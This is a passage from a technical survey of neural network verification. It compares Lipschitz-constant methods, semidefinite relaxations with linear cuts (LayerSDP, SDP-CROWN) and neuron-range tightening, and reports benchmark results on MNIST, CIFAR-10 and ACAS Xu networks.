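Part of the loss at h = 3 is avoidable. A certified radius only requires comparing x₀ with other inputs, not every pair of inputs, so the offset sectors from the controller section can replace the slope bounds, with the pre-activation at x₀ as the reference point. For h = 3, these sectors are [2/3, 1] and [0, 1/3]. The bound on |f(x) − f(0)|/|x| falls from 2 to 4/3, and the certified radius rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

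*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes computing local and global Lipschitz constants as qualitatively different problems. Bound propagation is not useful on a large domain, but for a small enough radius the local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time. Hashemi and colleagues saw the same transition in random tanh networks, where the ratio of local to global bounds rose towards 1 as the box grew.

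### The gain on one digit

Hashemi and colleagues isolate the effect of neuron ranges most clearly, because they ran the same program with both local and global slopes. The network was a robustly trained ReLU classifier for MNIST with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. They asked how much every pixel in one image of a "1" could change without altering the predicted class.

| | Global slopes | Local slopes |
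|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 14.38 | 6.75 |
| Certified change per pixel | 0.0277 | 0.0589 |

The ranges more than double the certified change. One image isn't much of a sample, though, and the paper gives no running times.

Both figures are probably well below what the network can tolerate. An image has 784 pixels, so changing each by up to ε can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 28ε, and the calculation divides by 28 to account for this. Dividing by 28 assumes that the network is most sensitive in a direction where every pixel changes equally. Bounding the scores over the box itself, as DeepSDP does, avoids the conversion.

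The ranges could be tighter too. Hashemi and colleagues adapt CROWN's linear bounds, but they replace each layer's pre-activations with a box before bounding the next layer. IBP computes the next layer's exact extremes over such a box, so their linear bounds can at best match IBP's. Carrying the bounds back to the input, as CROWN does, might stabilize more neurons.

They also applied the local slopes to a controller for the same unstable two-state plant as in the DeepSDP section. The largest invariant ellipse they found lies in a box of half-width 0.669, so its area is at most 1.41. DeepSDP's invariant box, with half-width 0.65, has an area of 1.69. The two networks differ, but these results give no sign that slope constraints are better for finding invariant sets. Slope constraints cover every pair of states, while invariance only requires comparing each state with the equilibrium.

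### Deep networks, one layer at a time

For deeper networks, the matrix gains a block for each layer. LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their Lipschitz constants. The product is still a valid bound, but each split makes it less accurate.

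*ECLipsE* (2024) avoids the cuts by choosing the multipliers one layer after another, for global slopes in [0, 1]. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend this to local slopes. Their method carries a matrix M from layer to layer with the property that

ΔyᵀMΔy ≤ |Δx|²

for every pair of inputs in a ball around x₀. It starts with M = I at the input and then repeats these steps:

1. For a neuron in the next layer with weight row w, compute the Lipschitz constant √(wM⁻¹wᵀ).
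2. Take as its range the pre-activation at x₀, plus or minus that constant times the ball's radius.
3. Read off the neuron's lowest and highest slope on this range.
4. Choose the layer's multipliers and update M.

The Lipschitz bounds give the neuron ranges that tighten the next Lipschitz bounds, so IBP doesn't need to be run separately. M also retains the dependencies between neurons, which IBP loses. Computation grows linearly with depth.

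Step 4 has three variants. Acc solves a small SDP with one multiplier per neuron, Fast uses one multiplier per layer, and CF uses a closed formula that takes almost no time. CF gets this formula by resetting the lowest slope of ordinary activation functions to 0, so ranges help it only where they reduce the highest slope.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never worsen the bound from the full SDP. The proof doesn't extend to the layer-by-layer variants, which fix each layer's multipliers before processing the rest of the network. In the paper's experiments, the bounds still fell steadily as the ball shrank. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, whose weight norms multiply to 3 × 10¹⁰, the bounds from Acc and Fast dropped to about 0.0015 as the radius went from 5 down to 1/3125. That is the norm of the gradient at the centre, and no valid constant can be smaller,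 so the bounds on the smallest balls are nearly tight.

At a fixed radius of 1, Acc, Fast, ECLipsE and the split version of LipSDP-Neuron usually gave similar constants on random networks with 30 to 70 layers. The exceptions were networks whose output is nearly flat on the ball, where Acc's bound was up to a billion times smaller than that of split LipSDP. In the comparison across widths, Acc was generally faster than LipSDP, although Acc ran on one core and LipSDP on three.

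On 20 test images, using a regularized MNIST classifier with three layers of 128 neurons, the Fast variant certified a mean radius 6.14 times as large as the product of the weight norms did. That product is a very crude global Lipschitz bound. Some of the improvement would also have come from a global SDP, and the experiment doesn't separate that part from the effect of the local slope bounds.

The printed slope formulas for tanh and ELU also give wrong values on some ranges. The tanh formula takes the highest slope from the end of the range nearer zero, even when the range contains zero. On [−1, 1] it gives 0.42 as both the lowest and highest slope, so tanh would get a Lipschitz constant of 0.42 although its slope at zero is 1. For ELU, which equals γ(eˣ − 1) for negative x, the formula gives a lowest slope of γ on negative ranges, where the true slope γeˣ is smaller. The large random networks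 and the MNIST classifier all use ELU. The paper's general rule, to take the smallest and largest derivative over the range, is correct, and the code may well follow it.

### One constant for all inputs, or one for each

Once a global constant has been computed, certifying any input takes a single division, whereas a local constant is valid for only one neighbourhood. At LipSDP's 5.2 seconds for 500 neurons, solving a separate program for each of 10,000 images would take more than 14 hours, and bisection over the box size would multiply that by the number of steps. Xu and Sivaranjani accordingly recommend global methods such as ECLipsE for large regions, where the two constants nearly coincide, and local methods for small or moderate regions around a particular input.

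## Image classifiers: linear cuts and bounds that scale

The SDP verifiers in this section bound the difference between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score over the box of images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. They do this directly, whereas the Lipschitz method goes through Euclidean distance. The SDP verifiers also start from neuron ranges, but the early versions left much of the information in those ranges unused.

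### The square root and the straight line

Take one ReLU neuron with range [l, u], and give an SDP two facts about it:

y(y − v) = 0 and (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0.

How large can y be for a given v? The true answer is max(v, 0), but an SDP enforces its constraints only on average over mixtures of states, as the DeepSDP section explained. The two facts can be rearranged as

(y − v/2)² = v²/4 and v² ≤ (l + u)v − lu.

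The average of a square is at least the square of the average. So if y and v now stand for averages over the mixture,

(y − v/2)² ≤ ¼ · (average of v²) ≤ ¼((l + u)v − lu),

and therefore

y ≤ v/2 + ½√((l + u)v − lu).

The two facts give no tighter bound, because a mixture in which y − v/2 is the same in every state can reach this one. Adding the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v doesn't tighten it either, since that mixture satisfies both on average.

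Linear methods use the chord instead, y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l). The curve and the chord both pass through (l, 0) and (u, u). If l = −u, the square root is constant and they coincide. Otherwise the curve lies above the chord between these points, so the chord is the tighter bound. The table also includes two stable neurons, for which the straight line joins the ends of the ReLU graph over [l, u].

| Range | v | True y | Straight line | Square root |
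|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [−1, 3] | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.618 |
| [−4, 0] | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| [1, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.118 |

For an unstable neuron, the gap is at most (u + l)²/(8(u − l)). On the range [−½, 3/2] this is 1/16, the difference between the bounds 7/16 and 3/8 in the DeepSDP section. The SDP's looseness is harder to justify in the stable rows, where it allows the third neuron an output of 0.5 even though its constraints imply that the neuron's pre-activation is never positive.

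Adding the straight line to the SDP as a constraint remedies this. The constraint is called a cut, meaning an extra inequality that holds for the real network but rules out some of the relaxation's false solutions.

Despite this looseness, the SDP's upper bound on y itself is exact when |l| ≤ 3u, because the curve is then still rising at v = u, where it is exact. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for conditions of this kind under which DeepSDP is exact, both for a single neuron and for networks with one hidden layer. When the input set is a box, their result requires a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron has its own input and the problem splits into single neurons. The result doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier, because every first-layer neuron mixes many pixels.

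### Adding the lines and splitting the matrix

Raghunathan and colleagues published the first SDP of this type for image classifiers in 2018. It solves for one large matrix containing the average of every product of two network variables. It uses the ranges only in quadratic constraints on the pixels and post-activations. DeepSDP's search for multipliers is the dual of such a program.

This is almost as good as constraining the pre-activations. If every input to a neuron satisfies a quadratic range constraint, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies one for the neuron's pre-activation too, with the range that a single IBP step would give, and the square-root bound holds with that range. But if linear propagation has found a tighter lower bound l on an unstable neuron's pre-activation, the program doesn't use it, because the post-activation range is [0, u] whatever l is.

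*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) adds the straight line for every neuron. It computes the ranges by symbolic interval propagation, which, like linear bound propagation, carries expressions in the input through the network. The resulting bound can't be worse than the bound from the earlier SDP or from the linear program built from the same lines. The line also forces an inactive neuron's output to zero, so deleting that neuron's row and column doesn't change the SDP's answer.

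Their other change was to split the large matrix. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the constraints don't involve most of the matrix's entries. The resulting method, LayerSDP, uses one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires matrices that share a layer to agree on it. A theorem about sparse matrices guarantees that matrices that agree in this way can be combined into one large positive semidefinite matrix, so the split doesn't change the bound.

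A small experiment by Batten and colleagues shows that the square-root problem can also affect whole networks. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the SDP without lines verified fewer images than the plain linear program at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer. LayerSDP did at least as well as either method, as it must, and ran about a hundred times as fast as the SDP without lines.

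FastSDP is a faster variant whose matrices have to agree on the average of each shared neuron but not on the averages of products. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, it verified 24% of the images in 31 seconds each. LayerSDP verified 75% in 545 seconds each, and the linear program verified 21%. Almost all of LayerSDP's advantage over the linear program on this network came from making the matrices agree on the averages of products, which also took most of the computing time.

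### More cuts, and branching

Two linear inequalities g ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 imply gh ≥ 0, and in an SDP of this kind the product is another linear constraint on the matrix. Examples from the DeepSDP section are ys ≥ 0 and (y − v)s ≥ 0, where s is the distance up to the chord. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) generate many such products and add them to a layerwise SDP a few at a time, since adding all of them would make the program too large. They report that the share of images certified rose from 35% to 70% for a network of about 1,000 neurons and from 0% to 82% for one of about 10,000.

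A different cut goes after the cause of the square root. In the identity y(y − v) = (y − v/2)² − v²/4, one square has a minus sign, and the bound is loose because a mixture can inflate the average of that square. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, prove that the ReLU equation of any neuron, written out in the variables of its layer and the previous one, has at most one such negative square. Call the quantity being squared t. From the neuron ranges, which they took from the verifier VeriNet, they compute an interval [t₁, t₂] for t and add the cut

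t² ≤ (t₁ + t₂)t − t₁t₂,

where t² stands for its average over the mixture.

If this isn't enough, the method splits [t₁, t₂] in half and solves one SDP for each half. For example, for the single neuron with range [−1, 3], the SDP without a split allows y = 1.618 at v = 1. Splitting the range at v = 1 makes that point an endpoint of both halves, where the bound is exact, so the excess disappears. Repeated splitting can in principle close the gap, but each split adds two more SDPs to solve.

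The table gives the results of this method on the first 100 test images, with the average solver time per image in brackets. All the networks classify MNIST digits except the last, which classifies CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. The first three networks are small and were trained in different ways. A name such as 6×100 means five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second column shows the share of images for which a standard attack found no altered version that the network misclassifies. No sound verifier can verify a larger share.

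| Network and ε | Attack fails | SDP without lines | LayerSDP | With t-cuts and splitting | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv, 0.1 | 94% | 82% (12,079 s) | 91% (2,036 s) | 92% (2,161 s) | 88% (8 s) |
| MLP-LP, 0.1 | 80% | 80% (50,733 s) | 80% (260 s) | 80% (284 s) | 80% (0.1 s) |
| MLP-SDP, 0.1 | 84% | 80% (43,156 s) | 84% (6,643 s) | 84% (6,800 s) | 76% (65 s) |
| 6×100, 0.026 | 91% | 52% (6,760 s) | 75% (1,034 s) | 80% (1,379 s) | 78% (238 s) |
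| 9×100, 0.026 | 86% | 22% (2,148 s) | 35% (446 s) | 47% (625 s) | 69% (461 s) |
| 6×200, 0.015 | 96% | 76% (25,850 s) | 92% (3,180 s) | 93% (3,875 s) | 84% (190 s) |
| CIFAR-10 3×20, 2/255 | 20% | 16% (7,804 s) | 17% (3,663 s) | 18% (5,315 s) | 17% (0.3 s) |

The third and fourth columns nearly isolate the effect of the straight lines, because splitting the matrix into layers affects only the time. The lines raise the share by up to 23 percentage points, on 6×100. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the shares without lines for the first three networks are identical to those Raghunathan and colleagues originally reported. If they were carried over from there, the ranges behind them may differ.

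The β-CROWN results in the last column limit the case for SDPs. β-CROWN combines linear propagation with splitting, which divides an unstable neuron's range at zero so that the neuron is stable in each half. On a GPU, it verified nearly as many images as the best SDP on the 6×100 network in about a sixth of the time, and on 9×100 it beat the best SDP by 22 points. The SDPs still verified more images on MLP-SDP and 6×200, but took 20 to 100 times as long.

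Batten and colleagues report that the plain linear program verified 65% of the images on MLP-Adv, while Lan and colleagues report 7%. The linear program depends entirely on its ranges, so different ranges could explain the gap, but neither paper discusses it. The branch-and-bound paper leaves the 2022 product cuts out of its comparison. If the network of about 1,000 neurons in the 2022 paper is 9×100, as the shared starting figure of 35% suggests, then the product cuts reached 70% on it and the later method only 47%.

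### Depth and numerical trouble

LayerSDP does much worse on 9×100 than on 6×100, and looseness that builds up from layer to layer may not be the only reason. Ueda and colleagues found that the feasible set of these programs tends to lose its interior as networks get deeper. They saw this in benchmark networks of two to nine layers with 100 neurons each, whatever the training method.

Their simplest fix was to delete the quadratic range constraints from the hidden layers and keep only those on the pixels. They tested it on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, using a solver in ordinary precision. They counted a program as solved if its primal and dual values agreed to within a millionth.

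| Layers | SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues | LayerSDP | Hidden range constraints deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Deleting the quadratic constraints loosened the bounds only slightly on the problems that every method could solve. Almost all of those problems involved networks of eight layers or fewer, so it's unclear how much the constraints would tighten the bounds for deeper networks. The experiment also deleted the constraints from a program that had no linear cuts. An obvious next step would be to keep the linear cuts and delete only the quadratic constraints, but Ueda and colleagues don't report such a run.

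Depth is less of an obstacle to speed. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) apply the kind of split used in LayerSDP to DeepSDP in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*. DeepSDP allows properties that relate the input to the output, such as |f(x)| ≤ κ|x|. These link the first layer to the last, so each block in their method, Chordal-DeepSDP, covers two neighbouring layers, the last layer and the constant. They prove that the blocks together are equivalent to the original LMI. A second version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, splits most of the blocks again. It is sound and was just as accurate in their experiments, but they only conjecture that it is always as accurate.

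The networks used to test Chordal-DeepSDP predict the motion of a cart balancing a pole, so there is no share of verified images to report. Chaining copies of a network together predicts more time steps and can make the combined network arbitrarily deep. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory at 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, on a machine with 692 GB. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 reached 30 time steps, which is 120 such layers. But part of DeepSDP's difficulty came from how the software posed the problem. Passing the dual program to the solver often made DeepSDP more than ten times as fast, and it was then faster than the first version of Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the larger tests.

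The ranges came from LiRPA, a library for linear bound propagation. In a test that bounded κ, the sector constraints were too weak for the solver to find a certificate without interval constraints on the post-activations. Interval constraints alone gave values of κ between 2.5 and 2.8, and adding the sector constraints tightened them.

Xue and colleagues leave out DeepSDP's pair constraints because of the counterexample by Pauli and colleagues, but that counterexample applies only to LipSDP. Pair constraints between neurons in the same layer would fit inside the existing blocks.

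For image classifiers, width is the more serious limit. A block has to hold two whole layers, and an MNIST image already has 784 pixels. Splitting by layers cannot shrink such a block.

### Doubly nonnegative relaxations

The cuts so far come from a much larger family of valid products. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) describes each neuron by its positive part y and its negative part n = y − v. Both are nonnegative, and ReLU is the condition yn = 0.

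Suppose we allow only mixtures of states in which every variable is nonnegative. If yn averages zero over such a mixture, then yn is zero in every state, because there are no negative values to cancel positive ones. So each state obeys the ReLU equation, and the relaxation is exact. (The false mixture in the DeepSDP section relied on a state with y = −½.) The matrices that such mixtures produce are called completely positive. Even deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

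The weaker doubly nonnegative relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, so the product of any two nonnegative variables must be nonnegative on average. These variables include slacks such as u − v and v − l, the distances from v to the ends of its range.

For a first-layer neuron, this already contains the straight line. Let l < 0 < u and define t = 1 − y/u − n/|l|. Since yn = 0,

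t = t² + y(u − v)/u² + n(v − l)/l².

The first term on the right is a square and the other two are products of nonnegative quantities, so t ≥ 0. Multiplying t ≥ 0 by u|l| and substituting y − v for n gives y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), the chord bound. The program finds this bound without anyone computing it beforehand.

The relaxation's drawback is that it needs a constraint for every pair of variables. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of unknowns from N² to about 2N by writing the large matrix as RRᵀ, where R has only two columns. RRᵀ is also automatically positive semidefinite. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there can be higher than the relaxation's true minimum, and if it is also higher than the network's true minimum, it isn't a valid lower bound.

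A certificate is therefore essential. It consists of multipliers that make a matrix built from the objective and the constraints positive semidefinite. For the ordinary SDP, the multipliers the solver returns normally show whether a solution is a global minimum. Here many nonnegativity constraints hold with equality at once, the multipliers aren't unique, and the ones the solver returns may fail this test even at a global minimum. Zhang and colleagues search the whole family of multipliers for those that maximize the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

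On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer 95% of the time, and the search certified all of those cases. On larger test networks, also with two inputs, it found the relaxation's optimum in 84–100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

These are impressive figures for a convex relaxation, but they come from networks so small that mixed-integer programming solves them exactly. The comparison used the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues without linear or product cuts, which might already close much of the gap. The method also doesn't save computation overall yet, because the search for a certificate is an SDP as large as the one it was meant to avoid. Solving that original SDP directly ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 layers of 11 neurons, so the method is still far from handling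 image classifiers.

### SDP-CROWN: an SDP bound inside linear propagation

The methods described so far use quickly computed ranges in an SDP that is slow to solve. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) instead uses one inequality, derived by hand from an SDP, in linear propagation, so it doesn't need an SDP solver.

The analysis instead covers all altered images within Euclidean distance ρ of the original, which form a ball. Linear propagation handles this ball poorly because it needs a separate range for each neuron to construct its linear bounds, so it encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

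Consider one layer of n neurons whose pre-activations form a vector x in a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ. Linear propagation needs a bound of the form

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h,

where the vector c comes from the later layers. α-CROWN chooses the slopes g and the offset h so that the bound holds over the whole box. SDP-CROWN can keep the slopes, but it recomputes h so that the bound need hold only over the ball.

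To find the new offset, take any λ > 0. Inside the ball, |x − x̂|² − ρ² is at most zero, so

c·ReLU(x) − g·x ≥ c·ReLU(x) − g·x + (λ/2)(|x − x̂|² − ρ²).

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is a sum with a separate term for each neuron, and we can minimize the terms one by one. With aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, the term for neuron i is

aᵢxᵢ + (λ/2)xᵢ² if xᵢ ≥ 0, and bᵢ|xᵢ| + (λ/2)xᵢ² if xᵢ < 0.

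Its smallest value is −min(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0)²/(2λ). Adding these up and restoring the constant gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − |x̂|²) + (1/λ) Σᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0)²].

This is the S-procedure with a single multiplier, λ, for a constraint that all the neurons in the layer share. Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from the dual of an SDP relaxation. An ordinary SDP would need about n² unknowns to couple a layer's n neurons, but here one extra parameter per layer is enough. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune λ together with α-CROWN's slopes.

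### Where the factor of √n comes from

Let the ball be centred at zero, and write mᵢ for min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). The best λ then gives

h = −ρ√(Σ mᵢ²), compared with h = −ρ Σ |mᵢ| for the box,

where g are the slopes that linear propagation would use. The sum of n numbers' sizes is at most √n times the root of their summed squares, with equality when all the sizes are the same. So √n is the largest possible improvement in the offset. (At one point the paper calls it the guaranteed minimum, which is a slip.)

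One example has 100 neurons, ρ = 1 and the function −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(x₁₀₀). The chord on [−1, 1] has slope ½, so every entry of g is −½. The offset is −50 for the box and −5 for the ball. The minimum of g·x over the ball is −5, so linear propagation gives a lower bound of −55 and SDP-CROWN gives −10, which is the true minimum.

Away from zero, the new offset can also be worse. A single neuron has no others to couple with, so the ball is just its range. If that range is [−1, 3], then x̂ = 1 and ρ = 2. When −ReLU(x) is bounded using the chord's slope, the chord's own offset is −0.75, while the best λ gives −0.875. The difference of 1/8 is the largest gap between the square root and the straight line on this range, so the new offset has the weakness of SDPs described at the start of this section as well as their strength. Both offsets are valid, so a verifier can keep the larger one.

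### Up to 65,000 neurons

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network, using one GPU. They retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, because otherwise few images would be robust to changes of the sizes tested. The table shows six of the nine networks. The last column uses the crudest global Lipschitz bound, the product of the layers' weight norms. Computing it takes at most about a second per network.

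| Network | Attack fails | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% (17 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
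| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 50.5% | 46% (25 s) | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 30.5% (133 s) | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

The CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, far too many for any SDP solver mentioned above. The new offset raises the share of images verified on this network from 2.5% to 63.5% and increases the time per image by about half. Elsewhere, the method sometimes took up to three times as long as α-CROWN. That is more than the "negligible overhead" claimed in the paper, but still modest relative to the gains in verification.

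α-CROWN is a weak opponent here, because these networks suit Lipschitz bounds and the balls suit them too. The product of norms is the fairer baseline, and the gain over it varies a lot. It is 16 points on the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge and only 2.5 on the MNIST one, where 88 seconds per image replace a single second for the entire network. The results also say little about the pixelwise changes in the earlier tables. For those the input set really is a box, and enclosing it in a box loses nothing.

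Only the fully connected MNIST network was small enough to compare SDP-CROWN with a full SDP. The full SDP, which used the tightest ranges that linear programming could find for every neuron, verified 53% of the images, one percentage point below the upper limit set by the attack. It took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds and verified 32.5%, fewer than β-CROWN with splitting. SDP-CROWN's result is more than 20 points below the full SDP's, although Chiu and colleagues describe their method's tightness as approaching that of SDPs.

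## ACAS Xu networks: computing tighter neuron ranges

Most of the methods described so far compute neuron ranges quickly before solving the semidefinite program (SDP). *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, May 2026) instead uses SDPs to compute the ranges, one hidden layer at a time, before solving the SDP that bounds the output. This takes far more computation, but it is feasible because the test networks have only 300 neurons each.

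ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed around a lookup table of more than 2 GB, but 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total can replace the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

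*Reluplex* (2017) defined ten properties of these networks that have since become a standard benchmark. Property φ₁ requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. It doesn't restrict the two angles, so the input set covers a full circle in two of its five dimensions. Such a wide input set is much harder for interval methods than slightly altered images are.

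### Why IBP ranges widen with depth

IBP passes only a box from one layer to the next. Ignoring activation functions, suppose y₁ and y₂ each lie in [−1, 1] and the next layer computes s = y₁ + y₂ and t = y₁ − y₂. IBP correctly gives [−2, 2] for both, but it keeps the whole square of pairs (s, t), while the possible pairs fill only the diamond |s| + |t| ≤ 2. If the following layer computes ½(s + t), which equals y₁, IBP returns [−2, 2] again because it allows the corner s = t = 2. This range is twice as wide as the true one, and another pair of such layers would double it again.

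*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this loss the wrapping effect, its standard name, and distinguishes it from the dependency problem.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) calculates how fast the IBP error grows when every layer is a random rotation of n neurons. The exact range of a neuron stays about the same as rotations are added, but the IBP range grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) with each one, which is 5.6 for layers of 50 neurons. ReLU halves the width of each range by turning [−r, r] into [0, r], which reduces the growth to a factor of nearly 3 per layer.

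Independent random weights behave the same way. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width in a two-layer linear network falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. At 500 neurons the ratio is 0.056, so the IBP range is about 18 times too wide.

### Removing the stable neurons

IBP ranges are loose, but they are still tight enough to show that some neurons are stable, and Khalife and colleagues remove these neurons before solving anything. For an inactive neuron, they delete the weights and bias that produce its pre-activation and the column of the next weight matrix that multiplies its output. For an active neuron, they replace the ReLU with the identity, so the next layer can use the neuron's affine function of the previous layer directly.

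Removing a stable neuron removes one row and one column from the SDP's matrix. For a full ACAS Xu network, the matrix has 306 rows: five for the inputs, 300 for the neurons and one for the constant. If half the neurons were stable, 156 rows would remain, with about a quarter as many entries. Solving time grows with between the cube and the sixth power of the number of neurons (see the first section), so the solver would be roughly 8 to 60 times as fast. The paper doesn't report how many neurons were stable.

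Active neurons are harder to remove than inactive ones, because substituting a neuron's affine expression into the next layer makes that layer depend on a layer further back. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* notes that this can introduce products of variables that the program doesn't model. This mainly affects programs that split the matrix by layers, since a single matrix for the whole network has an entry for every product. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) avoids connections that skip layers by merging each layer's active neurons into a smaller set of active neurons.

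Relusplitter, a benchmark in the field's 2026 competition, deliberately makes network properties harder to verify. It rewrites each network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. Some of the original networks come from ACAS Xu.

Removal is limited because, as Ueda and colleagues point out, even α-CROWN misses some inactive neurons, and finding all of them is almost as hard as the verification problem itself.

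### Polytopes between the layers

To shrink the ranges of the neurons that remain, Khalife and colleagues repeat the following steps from the first hidden layer to the last:

1. Choose a set of directions a in the space of the layer's post-activations y.
2. For each direction, solve an SDP for the smallest number b for which it can prove a·y ≤ b. Together these inequalities enclose y in a polytope.
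3. For each neuron in the next layer, find the smallest and largest pre-activation over the polytope with two linear programs.
4. Intersect the result with the neuron's IBP range, and remove any neuron that has turned out to be stable.

The directions always include the positive and negative directions of every coordinate axis. With these alone, the polytope is a box, usually smaller than IBP's. Other directions can cut off its corners. In the example above, the four inequalities ±s ± t ≤ 2 reduce the square to the exact diamond, and the linear program then gives the correct range [−1, 1] for ½(s + t).

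For ACAS Xu, Khalife and colleagues add 25 singular vectors of the next layer's weight matrix. This choice is sensible because the matrix stretches these directions the most, so errors along them grow more in the next layer than errors in other directions.

It might be better to use SDPs to bound the next layer's pre-activations directly. This takes two SDPs per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, or at most 100 per layer. The polytope takes 125 SDPs if no neurons have been removed, plus the linear programs. Given the same ranges in the earlier layers, the direct ranges also can't be wider. By linear programming duality, the linear program's bound on w·y is a nonnegative combination of the polytope's inequalities. The same combination of their certificates is a certificate for w·y, so the SDP's optimal bound is at least as tight. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

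### Coupling neurons in blocks

The SDPs for the hidden layers use only the current ranges and the exact ReLU constraints on single neurons. The final SDP also couples neurons. Khalife and colleagues divide the unstable neurons into blocks of up to ten and use products of the nonnegative quantities y and y − v within each block, as in the doubly nonnegative relaxation. A full block has 20 such quantities and 210 products. Coupling all 300 neurons of a network would give 180,300 products.

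These products contain DeepSDP's pair constraint. Because y(y − v) = 0 for every neuron,

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ − vᵢ + vⱼ) = −yᵢ(yⱼ − vⱼ) − yⱼ(yᵢ − vᵢ).

DeepSDP therefore uses only the sum of two products, with one multiplier for both. Here each product has its own multiplier, and the products yᵢyⱼ and (yᵢ − vᵢ)(yⱼ − vⱼ) can also be used.

For each block, the paper's program includes an unnecessary positive semidefinite matrix variable in addition to the nonnegative multipliers. This matrix adds a sum of squares to the activation constraints, which is nonnegative for any neuron values and only makes the LMI harder to satisfy. Setting the matrix to zero never loosens a bound, so an implementation could leave out up to thirty matrix constraints. These constraints may account for some of the long running times below.

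### Output intervals for property φ₁

The table gives the width of the proven interval for the clear-of-conflict score over the inputs of φ₁, averaged over the ACAS Xu networks. NNV and CORA are reachability tools that propagate other kinds of sets (star sets and zonotopes) through the network. A "bound" is one end of one output's interval, so each network has ten bounds for its five outputs.

| Method | Neuron ranges | Average width | Time |
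|---|---|---|---|
| SDP with exact ReLU constraints | IBP | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| SDP with coupled neurons | IBP | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| SDP with coupled neurons | IBP and polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytopes |
| NNV | its own | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | its own | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | its own | 5241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

Only the step from 128.2 to 93.1 isolates the effect of better ranges, because the two programs are otherwise the same. It narrows the interval by 27%. Coupling the neurons had already narrowed it by 30%. For the other four outputs, each step narrows the interval by 28% to 30%.

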